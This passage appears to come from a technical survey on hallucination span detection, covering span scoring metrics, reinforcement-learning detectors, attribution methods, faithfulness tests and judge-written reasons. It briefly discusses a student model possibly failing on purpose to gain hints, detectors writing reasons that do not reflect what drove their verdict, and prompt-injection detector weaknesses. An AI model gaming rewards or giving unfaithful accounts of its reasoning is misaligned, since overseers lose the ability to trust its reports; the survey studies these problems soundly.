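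A second difficulty is that the verdict applies to the whole claim. "The clinic opened in 2012" is contradicted, but only its last word is wrong, and "the clinic opened" also belongs to the supported claim about the beds. If the system records which output words went into each claim, it could highlight only the words that no supported claim uses. Here it would highlight "in 2012" and "is the largest in the county", which is close to ideal. This works because the sentence happens to contain a supported claim that shares the right words.

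A common way to locate faulty words in an output is to have the model copy them and then search the output for the copied text. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. An exact search fails if the model changes even a comma while copying, and it is ambiguous if "2012" occurs twice and only one occurrence is wrong. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) uses fuzzy matching, which accepts the closest passage even if a few characters differ. In that system, one language model extracts the suspicious spans and three others vote on them.

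Another solution is to avoid rewriting. Obeso and colleagues had the labeling model copy entities directly from the text, but discarded some copied spans that they could not confidently match to the original. The tokens in those spans then count as correct in the training data, even if they are wrong. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also checks entities against retrieved evidence, and tests whether the match holds when the evidence changes slightly.

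No mapping method can recover words that the splitting step has dropped. Words were dropped this way in about two in five errors in the medical test by Chen and colleagues.

### Scoring a highlight

Researchers evaluate a span detector by comparing its spans with those that annotators marked. In the clinic sentence, the true spans are "2012" and "is the largest in the county", a total of seven words. Suppose a detector marks "opened in 2012" and "largest in the county", also seven words, five of which are in the true spans.

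| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5 of the 7 marked words | 0.71 |
| Recall | 5 of the 7 truly unsupported words | 0.71 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 5 shared words / 9 words in either set | 0.56 |
| Exact-match F1 | 0 of 2 spans match exactly | 0 |

For a person checking the summary, these highlights are nearly as good as perfect ones, so a score of zero seems far too harsh. The score makes more sense if a program will delete whatever the detector marks, because the sentence would then read "The clinic with 40 beds and is the".

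IoU is lower than F1 unless the overlap is perfect or absent. For any one comparison, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank detectors the same way on a single output. Scores also depend on whether the measure uses characters or words. RAGTruth's official measure counts characters, which gives an F1 of 0.75 in the example because the words the detector missed ("is the") are short. Itkin uses words, and treats a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked span.

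Researchers also differ in whether they pool the characters of all outputs and compute one F1, or compute an F1 for each output and average them. Suppose the detector marks one word in an output that has no faults. In the pooled score, this adds a few wrongly marked characters, which lowers precision slightly. In the average, the output scores 0, whereas by the usual convention it would have scored 1 if the detector had marked nothing. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

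### Detectors that reason before they mark

A language model can also detect unsupported passages by listing them. Unlike a token classifier, it can reason in writing about the source and the output before it answers. Su and colleagues tested whether this reasoning helps. With two small Qwen models, it made little or no difference on a single attempt. But when the researchers let each model try many times and kept its best attempt, reasoning gave much better spans. The models could sometimes reach the right answer by reasoning, but not reliably.

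The team turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same problem and training shifts it toward the more successful ones. The reward for an attempt was its span F1, or 1 if the output had no faults and the model marked none. Full reward is easier to earn on a sound output, where an empty list is enough, than on a faulty one, where the model has to find the right words and a small mistake greatly lowers the reward. As training went on, the model marked less and less, so its precision stayed high while its recall fell.

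Cutting the reward for sound outputs would seem to be the obvious remedy, but it has no effect. The training method scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1.73. Halving the rewards also halves their mean and standard deviation, so the advantage stays at 1.73. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantage itself for sound outputs. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average recall across the three RAGTruth tasks rose from 0.47 to 0.51, and its average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.63.

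Some examples are so hard that every attempt by the student model scores zero, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, add a second language model as a teacher, which sees the correct spans but is instructed not to reveal them. When an attempt scores below 0.6, the teacher often points out the first step at which the reasoning went wrong and asks a leading question, and the student tries again. Each extra round lowers the final reward, so the student can't gain by failing on purpose to get hints. The finished detector runs without the teacher. When the researchers let the teacher give away facts from the answer, the student did about as well in training but slightly worse on new material (an F1 of 0.62 against 0.63).

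The hints helped most with short phrases that distort the logic of the source, where F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.31 for ordinary reinforcement learning. They did little for wrong numbers and dates. Finding a wrong date such as "2012" takes little reasoning beyond comparing two strings.

A detector's reasoning can also stray from the source. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) require the detector to quote the relevant source passage at every step of its check. They had found that wrong spans from earlier reasoning detectors were strongly associated with reasoning that cited no evidence. Their method improved span detection on RAGTruth and on a set of news summaries, with a small amount of extra reasoning.

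### How accurate the spans are

These are pooled character scores on the RAGTruth test set. The first two rows come from Niu and colleagues.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| LettuceDetect, larger version (Kovács and Recski) | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, prompted to reason | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
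| o3, prompted to reason | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 14-billion-parameter reasoning detector (Su and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 4-billion-parameter reasoning detector (Dong and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Even the best of these detectors leaves 40% of the unsupported text unmarked, and a third of what it marks is actually supported. Deciding whether an output contains any unsupported text is much easier. On that task the same detector has an F1 of 0.85 and LettuceDetect has 0.79. So a trust label can be right fairly often while the highlights beneath it are wrong.

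GPT-5 finds more of the unsupported text than any trained detector in the table, but annotators had not marked 69% of what it flagged. Some of those flags may be real faults that the annotators missed, or reflect a stricter standard for support. Detectors trained on RAGTruth have an advantage on this test because they learn the annotators' habits as well as the task. GPT-5 and o3 are 2025 models, and the strongest current models may well do better.

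Reasoning adds a modest gain. LettuceDetect does no reasoning and has about a tenth as many parameters as Dong's detector, which writes about 750 tokens before each answer. Dong and colleagues ran the finished detector ten times and it scored a steady 0.63, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the same model trained with two earlier reinforcement learning methods. They trained each version only once, so chance variation in training could account for part of the difference.

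The best-known comparison for languages other than English is Mu-SHROOM, a task at the 2025 SemEval competition in which teams had to find hallucinated spans in text that language models had written in multiple languages. The system built by Hikal and colleagues placed first in Arabic and Basque, and second or third in six other languages. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, adapted two existing detectors, one of which had relied only on the model's own knowledge, and reached an average IoU of 0.53. If every output had that IoU, the F1 would be 0.69. This figure can't be compared with the lower RAGTruth results because the tasks and averaging methods differ too much.

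Newer test sets can make detectors look better than they are. Dong's detector scored an F1 of 0.74 on the English part of PsiloQA, a multilingual set it had not trained on. But so much of that text is hallucinated that a program that marked every word would score about 0.69, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 1. The same program would score about 0.1 on RAGTruth. The detector's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning on PsiloQA was also too small to rule out chance.

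Kovács and colleagues report an F1 of 0.69 for a 2-billion-parameter model on their mix of code, tool output and documents, and 0.60 on the part that comes from coding agents. Their test errors come from the same insertion process as the training errors, which probably raises the scores.

### Where people draw the boundaries

Detectors fall short of perfect accuracy partly because people disagree about which words are hallucinated. Two annotators independently labeled every RAGTruth response, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The two agreed on whether there was a hallucination in 91.8% of responses, but span-level agreement was only 78.8%. Annotators for Mu-SHROOM also often disagreed about where the hallucinated spans lay. A detector that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore still make errors when scored against another, although the 78.8% is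 not an F1 score and so doesn't set a ceiling for the figures in the table.

In one example from RAGTruth, the source explains that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. A model wrote "highest 75%", and the annotation marks both words as the error. Changing either word would fix it, giving "lowest 75%" or "highest 25%". A detector that marks only "highest" has arguably found the error, but its character F1 on that span is 0.78 because it didn't mark "75%".

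In another example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both parts of that advice come from the source, but combining them is an error. The annotation covers the whole eleven-word phrase, though another annotator might reasonably have marked only the numbers.

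In training, Dong and colleagues' teacher stops giving hints once an attempt reaches an F1 of 0.6, partly so that the student doesn't learn the annotators' mistakes. For *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues avoided the problem by labeling only whole responses, because they found smaller units too hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summarizing and programming.

### Faults with no span to mark

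Suppose the clinic's source also reports that the clinic closed in 2020, and the summary reads "The clinic opened in 2011 with 40 beds." Every word is supported, so a token classifier has nothing to flag, but a reader would think the clinic is still open. RAGTruth's four types don't include omissions, so a classifier trained on it has no labeled examples of them. A claim-checking pipeline would mark both of the summary's claims as supported.

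To find omissions, a system has to split the source into claims and look for each one in the output. Most will be missing from a summary, which is supposed to leave things out, so a person or another system has to decide which omissions matter. Any words to highlight will be in the source.

A contradiction within the output doesn't always show which words are wrong. If the summary mentions 40 beds in its first sentence and 60 in its fourth, at least one figure is wrong. If a source gives the number, the detector can mark any figure that disagrees with it. Without such a source, the detector can establish only that the two figures conflict. Marking only "60" would suggest that 40 is right, and marking both would flag a figure that may be correct.

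## Tracing a whole-output score back to the words that drove it

Most judge models and many other detectors return one number for the entire output rather than a score for each token. To turn that number into a highlight, a developer has to work out how much each part of the text contributed to it, which researchers call attribution. The words that moved the score will be the incorrect ones only if the detector is good.

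Machine translation researchers took up this problem early. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which six systems had to rate whole translations and identify the words that lowered each rating.

### Deleting words and scoring again

The simplest method is to delete a span, run the detector again and see how far the score falls. Suppose a detector gives these scores to versions of the clinic sentence (the numbers are invented, and this is a better detector than the imaginary one earlier):

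| Version | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.82 | |
| Without "2012" | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Without "is the largest in the county" | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Without both | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Without "40 beds" | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A display based on these drops would highlight the two faults and not the bed count, which is what an editor needs. But the drops from deleting each fault separately add up to only 0.61, while deleting both together lowers the score by 0.72. When only one fault is deleted, the other keeps the score fairly high, so each separate drop understates what the deleted words contributed.

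The shortfall can be much worse. If a detector gave 0.82 to any output with at least one fault, deleting just one fault from an output with two would leave the score unchanged, so the method would highlight neither.

Deletion needs only the detector's score, so it works on a commercial service that returns nothing else. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which masks one word at a time to find the words that make a model refuse a request, reports needing L + 1 runs for a text of L tokens. The 15-word clinic sentence would need 16. If the service returns only a label, the developer can see only the deletions that flip it. Some judge models also score the same text slightly differently each time, so a drop of 0.01 may be noise.

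### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are spans of text. The calculation removes all the spans, then puts them back one at a time and records how much each one raises the score. A span's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order.

With the rest of the clinic sentence held fixed, the two faults can return in two orders:

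| Order | "2012" adds | The "largest" claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| "2012" first | 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38 | 0.82 − 0.48 = 0.34 |
| "Largest" claim first | 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.395 |

The averages sum to 0.72, the full joint drop, because the contributions within each order always add up to that total. For the detector that gives 0.82 to any output with a fault, each fault would get 0.36 instead of zero (assuming the clean text still scores 0.10).

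For N spans, the value of span i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other spans, and v(S) is the score when only the spans in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the spans in S come before i.

The method needs only scores, but for N spans it needs 2ᴺ of them, which is 4 for two spans, 32,768 for the 15 words of the clinic sentence, and over a billion for 30 words. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, faced this problem with reward models, which give a finished output a single score that is used to train another model. They used whole phrases or sentences as the players and grouped them by grammar. To value a phrase, they tried combinations within its own group but kept or removed every other group as a whole. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates Shapley values, typically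 from a sample of the combinations.

### Gradients

A developer who has the detector's weights can avoid many of these runs by using gradients. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if one of the numbers representing a token changed slightly. Input × gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for each token. One forward and one backward run through the network give attributions for all the tokens.

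As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this approximates the effect of a tiny change, and removing a word is not a tiny change. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a path from a blank baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

The clinic scores show the difference. Let a and b run from 0 to 1 as "2012" and the "largest" claim go from absent to present. This formula reproduces all four scores:

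F = 0.10 + 0.38a + 0.45b − 0.11ab

The gradient for a is 0.38 − 0.11b. With both faults present, it is 0.27, the same as the drop from deleting "2012". If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, b averages 0.5 along the way, so the average gradient is 0.325, which is the Shapley value. A real detector's score doesn't follow such a simple formula, so the methods usually give somewhat different results. But the attributions from integrated gradients still sum to the difference between the real score and the baseline score.

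Integrated gradients usually takes dozens of runs. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) uses it because it is faster than a common version of SHAP and works on any network whose gradients are available. Like activations, gradients are rarely available for closed models.

The developer also has to decide which layer of the network to trace the score to. At the input, the numbers that represent "2012" are the same whether the source gives 2011 or 2012. *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* therefore argues that attribution to raw input tokens can hardly find errors, and traces the score to deeper layers, where a token's numbers already reflect its context. The error is a mismatch between source and output, so "2011" in the source may matter to the score as much as "2012" in the output, and a display could usefully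 show both.

Gradients can trace a score to things other than words. *FaithSCAN* (2026) applies input × gradient to a detector for answers about images and separates the effect of each token's probability and entropy from the effect of its meaning. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses a similar calculation to trace a hallucination probe's score to components of the network, which is more useful to a developer than to an editor.

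### Attention weights

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer computes attention weights that determine how much information each token takes from the others. The weights are available after a single run, which makes them convenient to display as a highlight.

The well-known objection to using attention weights is that a large weight need not mean a large effect. The weight multiplies another list of numbers, and later layers may make little use of the result. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give this as a reason for needing other methods. Cao and colleagues add that the last layer's weights don't reflect what earlier layers did. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't show that a word lowered the score.

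Attention is more informative when combined with gradients. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) traced the scores of two translation-rating programs to individual words and compared those words with errors that experts had marked. For UniTE, which processes the translation together with the source and a reference translation, the AUC was 0.61 for gradients, 0.66 for attention and 0.69 for the two combined. For COMET, which processes each sentence separately, measuring how closely each translated word resembled the reference words did slightly better than the combination. These figures measure how well the highlights find errors, so they don't establish that the highlighted words drove the score.

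| Method | Access needed | Detector runs for the clinic sentence, word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Score | 16 |
| Exact Shapley values | Score | 32,768 |
| Input × gradient | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually dozens, forward and backward |
| Attention weights | Attention weights | 1 |

### Testing whether a highlight is faithful

If a highlight is faithful, removing the marked words should lower the score, and keeping only those words should leave it high. Researchers measure this with two quantities:

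Comprehensiveness = score of full text − score without the marked words

Sufficiency = score of full text − score of the marked words alone

For a highlight that covers both clinic faults, comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. If the marked words alone scored 0.76, sufficiency would be 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Neither figure means much without a comparison, because removing almost anything may lower a score. *endoExplain* (2026) tested five attribution methods on a program that classifies colonoscopy images. On images with high scores, removing the regions the methods marked lowered the score by 0.52 to 1.69 on average (on the program's internal scale). All five methods would have looked faithful without a random control, but removing random regions lowered the score more, by 1.91.

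Results for text are mixed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared attribution methods with random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Given equal computing time on six datasets, integrated gradients and other popular methods did not consistently beat random search, but a more systematic search that the team designed did. A single random pick of words is much easier to beat. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), integrated gradients on a Llama model had a combined masking score of 61.6 on reading comprehension, against 1.8 for random tokens, but on factual recall its lead was only 14.6 to 8.6.

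The number of words removed also affects the result. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that a suitable number is hard to choose and varies by dataset, which makes scores hard to compare. Hase and colleagues average over several proportions, keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text for the sufficiency test.

Huang and Chan found a problem in tests that blank words at random, using each word's attribution as its chance of being kept. A method that gives every word a high attribution keeps more of the text, so it can look better for that reason alone. They correct this by raising each method's attributions to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. For example, attributions of 0.8 and 0.6 keep 70% of the words, while their squares, 0.64 and 0.36, keep 50%. After this correction, no method was best overall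 on the test of keeping the important words.

### When deletion leaves unnatural text

Deleting "2012" leaves "The clinic opened in with 40 beds", and a detector's training data may include few sentences like that. The score could change because the error is gone or because the grammar is broken.

Hase and colleagues argue that a detector's output on text unlike its training data depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers from which training started. Highlights based on that output, and tests of those highlights, therefore also depend partly on chance, even though people expect a highlight to reflect what the detector learned from its data.

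One reply is to replace words instead of deleting them. Replacing "2012" with "that year" keeps the sentence grammatical. Replacing it with the correct year, "2011", tests more specifically whether the score depends on the year being wrong or only on a year being present. If deleting the year lowers the score but correcting it doesn't, the detector is probably reacting to dates in general. The "largest" claim has no corrected version, but deleting the whole clause still leaves a natural sentence. For video, where content is harder to remove, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content in question and, as a control, deletes the same number of items at random.

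Another method, ROAR, removes the highlighted content from the data and retrains the model, so that inputs with missing content resemble those it was trained on. But this tests a new model rather than the one that produced the highlights, and it can evaluate highlights only in large sets. Hase and colleagues instead train the original model on both each text and a copy with most of its tokens randomly masked. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

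Their masked copies keep the original label, which is a problem for a fault detector because a copy of the clinic sentence with both faults masked would still be labeled faulty. To correct the label, the developer would need to know where the faults are, and could then train a token classifier instead.

### Results on safety and hallucination detectors

Recent tests of this kind mostly concern guardrails, which are detectors for unsafe content. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents one that classifies a user's prompt and marks words as responsible for the classification, using separate parts of the network for the two predictions. *xCOMET* (2023) has a similar design for translation, with no explicit link between the error spans and the overall score. In such a system, the highlighted words could look convincing but have little to do with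 the classification or score.

Islam and Surdeanu therefore masked the marked words and ran the classifier again. On one dataset, its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.67 with one word masked, 0.52 with two and 0.40 with three. On another, masking three words lowered it only from 0.87 to 0.77, so the verdicts there must have rested more on the remaining text. The marked words clearly matter, but we can't tell from the drops alone how much masking three arbitrary words would lower F1.

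The paper also compares the highlights with word labels written by GPT-4o-mini. The guardrail's highlights had an F1 of up to 0.80, far above SHAP's best of 0.46. This doesn't mean SHAP is less faithful, because the guardrail was trained on labels of the same kind, and SHAP may have correctly identified other words that the classifier relied on.

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a model to mark the parts of a user's messages that led to an unsafe conversation. They deleted the 15% of the user's words that the model ranked highest, or random words as a control, and rescored the conversation with two outside guardrails. Llama Guard changed its verdict to safe in 50.6% of cases when the highest-ranked words were deleted, compared with 17.7% when random words were deleted. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%. Deleting words from a list of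 suspicious vocabulary changed about 7% of verdicts for either guardrail.

However, most of the effect came from choosing the right messages. On the team's own detector, deleting the marked words changed 48.4% of verdicts, while deleting random spans within the same messages changed 44.0%. This would be good evidence for highlighting a whole passage but weak evidence for highlighting particular words in it.

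Snyder and colleagues tried to use attribution itself to detect hallucinations. They expected a correct answer to depend on a few key words of the question and an invented one to depend on many. The pattern appeared in some examples, but detectors trained on the attributions were close to random more than half the time.

### Highlights that expose a bad detector

Developers can use faithful highlights to find a detector's faults.

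*PIDS-Bench* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack a model's instructions. One detector adds up a weight for each word, so each word's contribution to the score is known exactly. Many of its large weights are on security vocabulary such as "system", "tool" and "disregard", and it gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help securing a system against attack. Its largest weights are on words like "and", "the" and "you". A faithful highlight would include these words even if they looked odd, and a developer who filtered them out to tidy the display would hide part of the detector's problem.

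Programs that try to detect machine-written text have similar faults. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) applied SHAP to a machine-written news story that one such program had mistaken for human writing. The word that pushed the score furthest toward "human" was "Harding", the name of a tourist the model had invented. A hallucination detector with the same fault would treat invented details as a sign of reliability. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes from a SHAP analysis that a detector had learned features of the machine-written texts in its training data rather than of machine writing in general.

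Hallucination detectors can learn such shortcuts from their test sets. In *PARALLAX*, a program that only compared the wording of right and wrong answers had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark, so a detector could do equally well there without checking any facts. Attribution can also reveal rules that don't carry over to other models. *TPA* (2025) found that a signal tied to how one part of the network contributes to numerals pointed toward hallucination in a small Llama 2 model but away from it in a larger one.

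A missing highlight can point to a weakness in the scoring model. Rei and colleagues inserted serious errors into correct translations and found that COMET's attributions often missed wrong numbers and names, as well as negations. They suspect that COMET gives almost identical representations to sentences that differ only in such details. A detector with this weakness would miss "2012", even if it handled the "largest" claim well.

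Reliance on length is harder to see in a highlight because length belongs to no particular word. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the average length of several answers detected a Mistral model's wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for Eigenscore and 0.73 for semantic entropy. If a detector relies on length, deleting any clause lowers the fault score, and longer clauses look more suspicious. A developer can check for this by padding the text without changing its meaning. If "with 40 beds" becomes "with a total of 40 beds" and the fault score rises, the detector is reacting to something other than the facts.

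## Writing the stated reason and testing it

Highlights on "2012" and "is the largest in the county" leave the clinic editor to work out what is wrong with each. A developer can supply the answer in three ways: have a judge model write it, fill a template with evidence that a checking program found, or translate a model's internal activity into text. For "2012", the results might look like this:

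| Method | Possible reason | Where the content comes from | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-written | "The summary misstates the opening year, which the source gives as 2011." | A language model's reading of the source and the output | A convincing account of something that didn't affect the score |
| Template | "Source: 2011. Output: 2012." | Values that a program extracted | The wrong piece of evidence |
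| Translated activations | "A founding date that may not match earlier text" | The numbers inside a model as it processes "2012" | Invented details |

### Filling a template

Templates suit claim-checking pipelines, which already produce a claim, a piece of evidence and a verdict. The program only has to put the two years into a fixed sentence, which takes almost no computation. It can't introduce a third year because it generates no text of its own.

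Such a reason faithfully explains the flag if the same comparison produced it. A developer who adds templates to another kind of detector loses that guarantee. Suppose a token classifier flags "2012", and a separate program searches the source for a year to put beside it and finds 2011. The resulting sentence is true, but it may not be why the classifier flagged "2012", because the classifier may flag most dates.

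A template can also present the wrong evidence. If the source mentions that the clinic expanded in 2014, the search could pick that year by mistake, and the user would see a correct flag with a false reason. When there is no evidence to insert, as with "is the largest in the county", the template's wording can determine whether the reason is true. If the search missed a comparison, "The source makes no such comparison" would be false, but "The search found no comparison with other clinics" would still be true.

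Some faults don't fit a template. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, the model joined two correct statements into a false one. A template would show "weeks 20 to 32" from the output beside "weeks 20 and 32" from the source, and the flag would look like a mistake. Explaining the model's error takes a sentence about how the two statements relate, which a judge model can write.

### GLIDER

In *GLIDER*, Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (2024) presented an early judge model that returns a reason, highlights and a score in one reply. The developer gives it a text, a pass criterion such as "Does the summary agree with the source?", and a rubric that defines each score. GLIDER first writes its reasoning as bullet points, then lists the words or phrases most important to the score, and finally gives the score on a scale of 0 to 1, 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. It has 3.8 billion parameters, which is small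 enough for a company to run it without sending customers' data elsewhere.

Most of GLIDER's training data came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. For each single-text example, a script combined one of 183 criteria with one of 685 subject areas and picked a score at random. Llama wrote a rubric, a text that deserved the score, and reasons for the score. It also wrote a wrong score with bad reasons, which GLIDER later learned to avoid. After Llama checked the examples again, the team removed 18,258 of them, nearly 15%, for problems such as duplication and bad formatting. They also added samples from eight existing datasets.

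In these examples the score came before the reasons, although GLIDER writes its reasons first. The instructions also required Llama to make the reasoning look like "a genuine standalone answer from a human". The reasons may still be accurate, because Llama wrote each text to fit an assigned score. But they justify scores that a script had chosen, so they can't show GLIDER how to report what influenced its own scores.

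The highlights have a similar weakness. The team defines them as the words that most influence the model's decision, which is what a faithful highlight should contain. But to produce examples, the team gave Llama that definition and asked it for a list. The list is Llama's prediction of which words matter. Even if it accurately recorded what influenced Llama, GLIDER is a different model and might respond to different words.

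Training with highlights improved the scores. GLIDER's average correlation with human ratings was 0.534, compared with 0.480 for a version trained without them. GPT-4o reached 0.548, and the small Phi model on which GLIDER is based reached 0.328. The correlation for whether a summary is consistent with its source, the rating closest to fault detection, rose from 0.418 to 0.522. The gain was smaller for choosing the better of two texts, where F1 rose from 0.754 to 0.776.

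The GLIDER paper suggests that listing phrases helps the model focus on certain parts of the text. That is plausible because GLIDER writes the list before the score, so the list can affect it. But the gain doesn't show that the listed words drove the score. The extra text might help for another reason, or the training examples with highlights might teach the task better.

Three annotators then checked 100 outputs. They judged the reasoning correct in 91.8% of cases, the highlights relevant in 90.5% and the score correct in 91.7%. This is good evidence that the highlights are relevant, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the score. Testing that would have required deleting the highlighted words and scoring the text again, as in the tests for attribution methods.

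Two examples in the paper show what the reasons are like. In one, the supplied context wrongly names George R. R. Martin as the author of Harry Potter, and the output names J. K. Rowling. The criterion is only agreement with the context, so GLIDER correctly reports a contradiction. Its highlights include both names, although Martin's appears only in the context and so can't be marked in the output. The other example is a question in Turkish about whether children under 11 receive a certain medicine. GLIDER criticizes it for suggesting an age group without medical evidence. The criticism is fluent and specific, but the question makes no claim that could be misinformation.

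### Reason first or verdict first

Each token a language model writes can depend only on the tokens before it. The stated reason can therefore influence the verdict only if the model writes the reason first.

The detector that Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, describe gives its verdict first. Asked whether an answer contains a hallucination, it replies "No" or "Yes", and after "Yes" it adds a reason. The fault score comes from the probabilities of the first token:

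score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78, and the detector flags anything that scores 0.5 or above. The score is final before any of the reason is written.

The training data separate the verdict from the reason even further. Public datasets such as HaluEval label answers as hallucinated or not but don't explain why, so the team had GPT-4 write an explanation for each answer already labeled as hallucinated. The detector may learn to predict the label from something other than what the explanation describes, such as the telltale wording that *PARALLAX* found in HaluEval. It would then base its "Yes" on the wording but write a reason about the facts. A false alarm would be especially misleading because every "Yes" in the training data precedes a description of a fault, so after a mistaken "Yes" the detector will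 probably invent one.

Writing the label before the reason is faster. The label is ready after one token, and the system needs to write reasons only for flagged outputs. If the reason comes first, the user has to wait for all of it before seeing the label.

Reasoning first can also make the score less useful as a probability. Once a judge has written two bullet points about faults, it will usually give a low grade with near certainty, even if it could easily have written different bullet points. Running the judge several times and averaging the grades would recover some of that uncertainty, but would take several times as much compute.

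A developer can test whether a reason written before the grade affected it. The developer stops the judge after it writes the reason, changes "the source gives 2011" to "the source also gives 2012", and lets the judge finish. If the grade doesn't change, that sentence didn't determine it. The grade may have depended directly on the source, or on something the judge never wrote down.

Reasons written before the verdict may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge with that ability could reach a verdict before writing anything, then write a reason that leads to it.

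### Fixed fields and named rules

Some later detectors return fixed fields instead of GLIDER's free-form bullet points. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for answers about satellite and aerial images. The detector reports whether there is a hallucination, its general category and specific type, the cause, the relevant visual evidence, and a justification. The paper's examples include invented objects, wrong colors, wrong positions and omissions, such as failing to notice vehicles entering a parking lot. A field that names an omission is particularly useful because an omission leaves no words in the output to highlight.

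A developer can check separate fields more easily than a paragraph. However, Liu and colleagues trained the fields to different standards. A majority vote of three judge models decided whether each training example contained a hallucination, but the text for the cause, evidence and justification came mainly from a single judge. The team then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded a valid format, the right verdict and the right type, and penalized repetition. Neither the rewards nor the penalty depended on whether the stated cause or evidence was true, so the verdicts could improve while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

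When the detector guides the training of another model, it also receives the correct answer to the question. It would not have this when producing a trust label for a live answer.

Han and colleagues also give the stated reason to a second model, which uses it to rewrite the faulty answer, with a reported accuracy of 80.7%. This suggests that the reasons are useful, but the second model might have made many of the corrections from the source alone.

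For safety classifiers, the stated reason is often just the name of the rule. OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective return scores for set categories, such as toxicity, insults and threats. Meta's Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, a code for each category violated, from a list that developers can replace with their own. The user learns which rule the classifier applied but not which words broke it.

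Han and colleagues chose not to name categories in their classifier for user requests because their system rejects every unsafe request regardless of type, and because the categories overlap. Abuse aimed at a minority, for example, is both toxic and biased. This choice makes sense for deciding what to block, but it is less helpful to someone whose harmless request gets blocked and who wants to know which rule it seemed to break.

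Microsoft's groundedness detection, a commercial service, can produce its verdict without the GPT model that writes the optional reason. The reason therefore may not describe how the service reached its verdict, even when the facts in it are correct.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to read the model's activations directly, so that the reason doesn't depend on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for texts that allow a close reconstruction. The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

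FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

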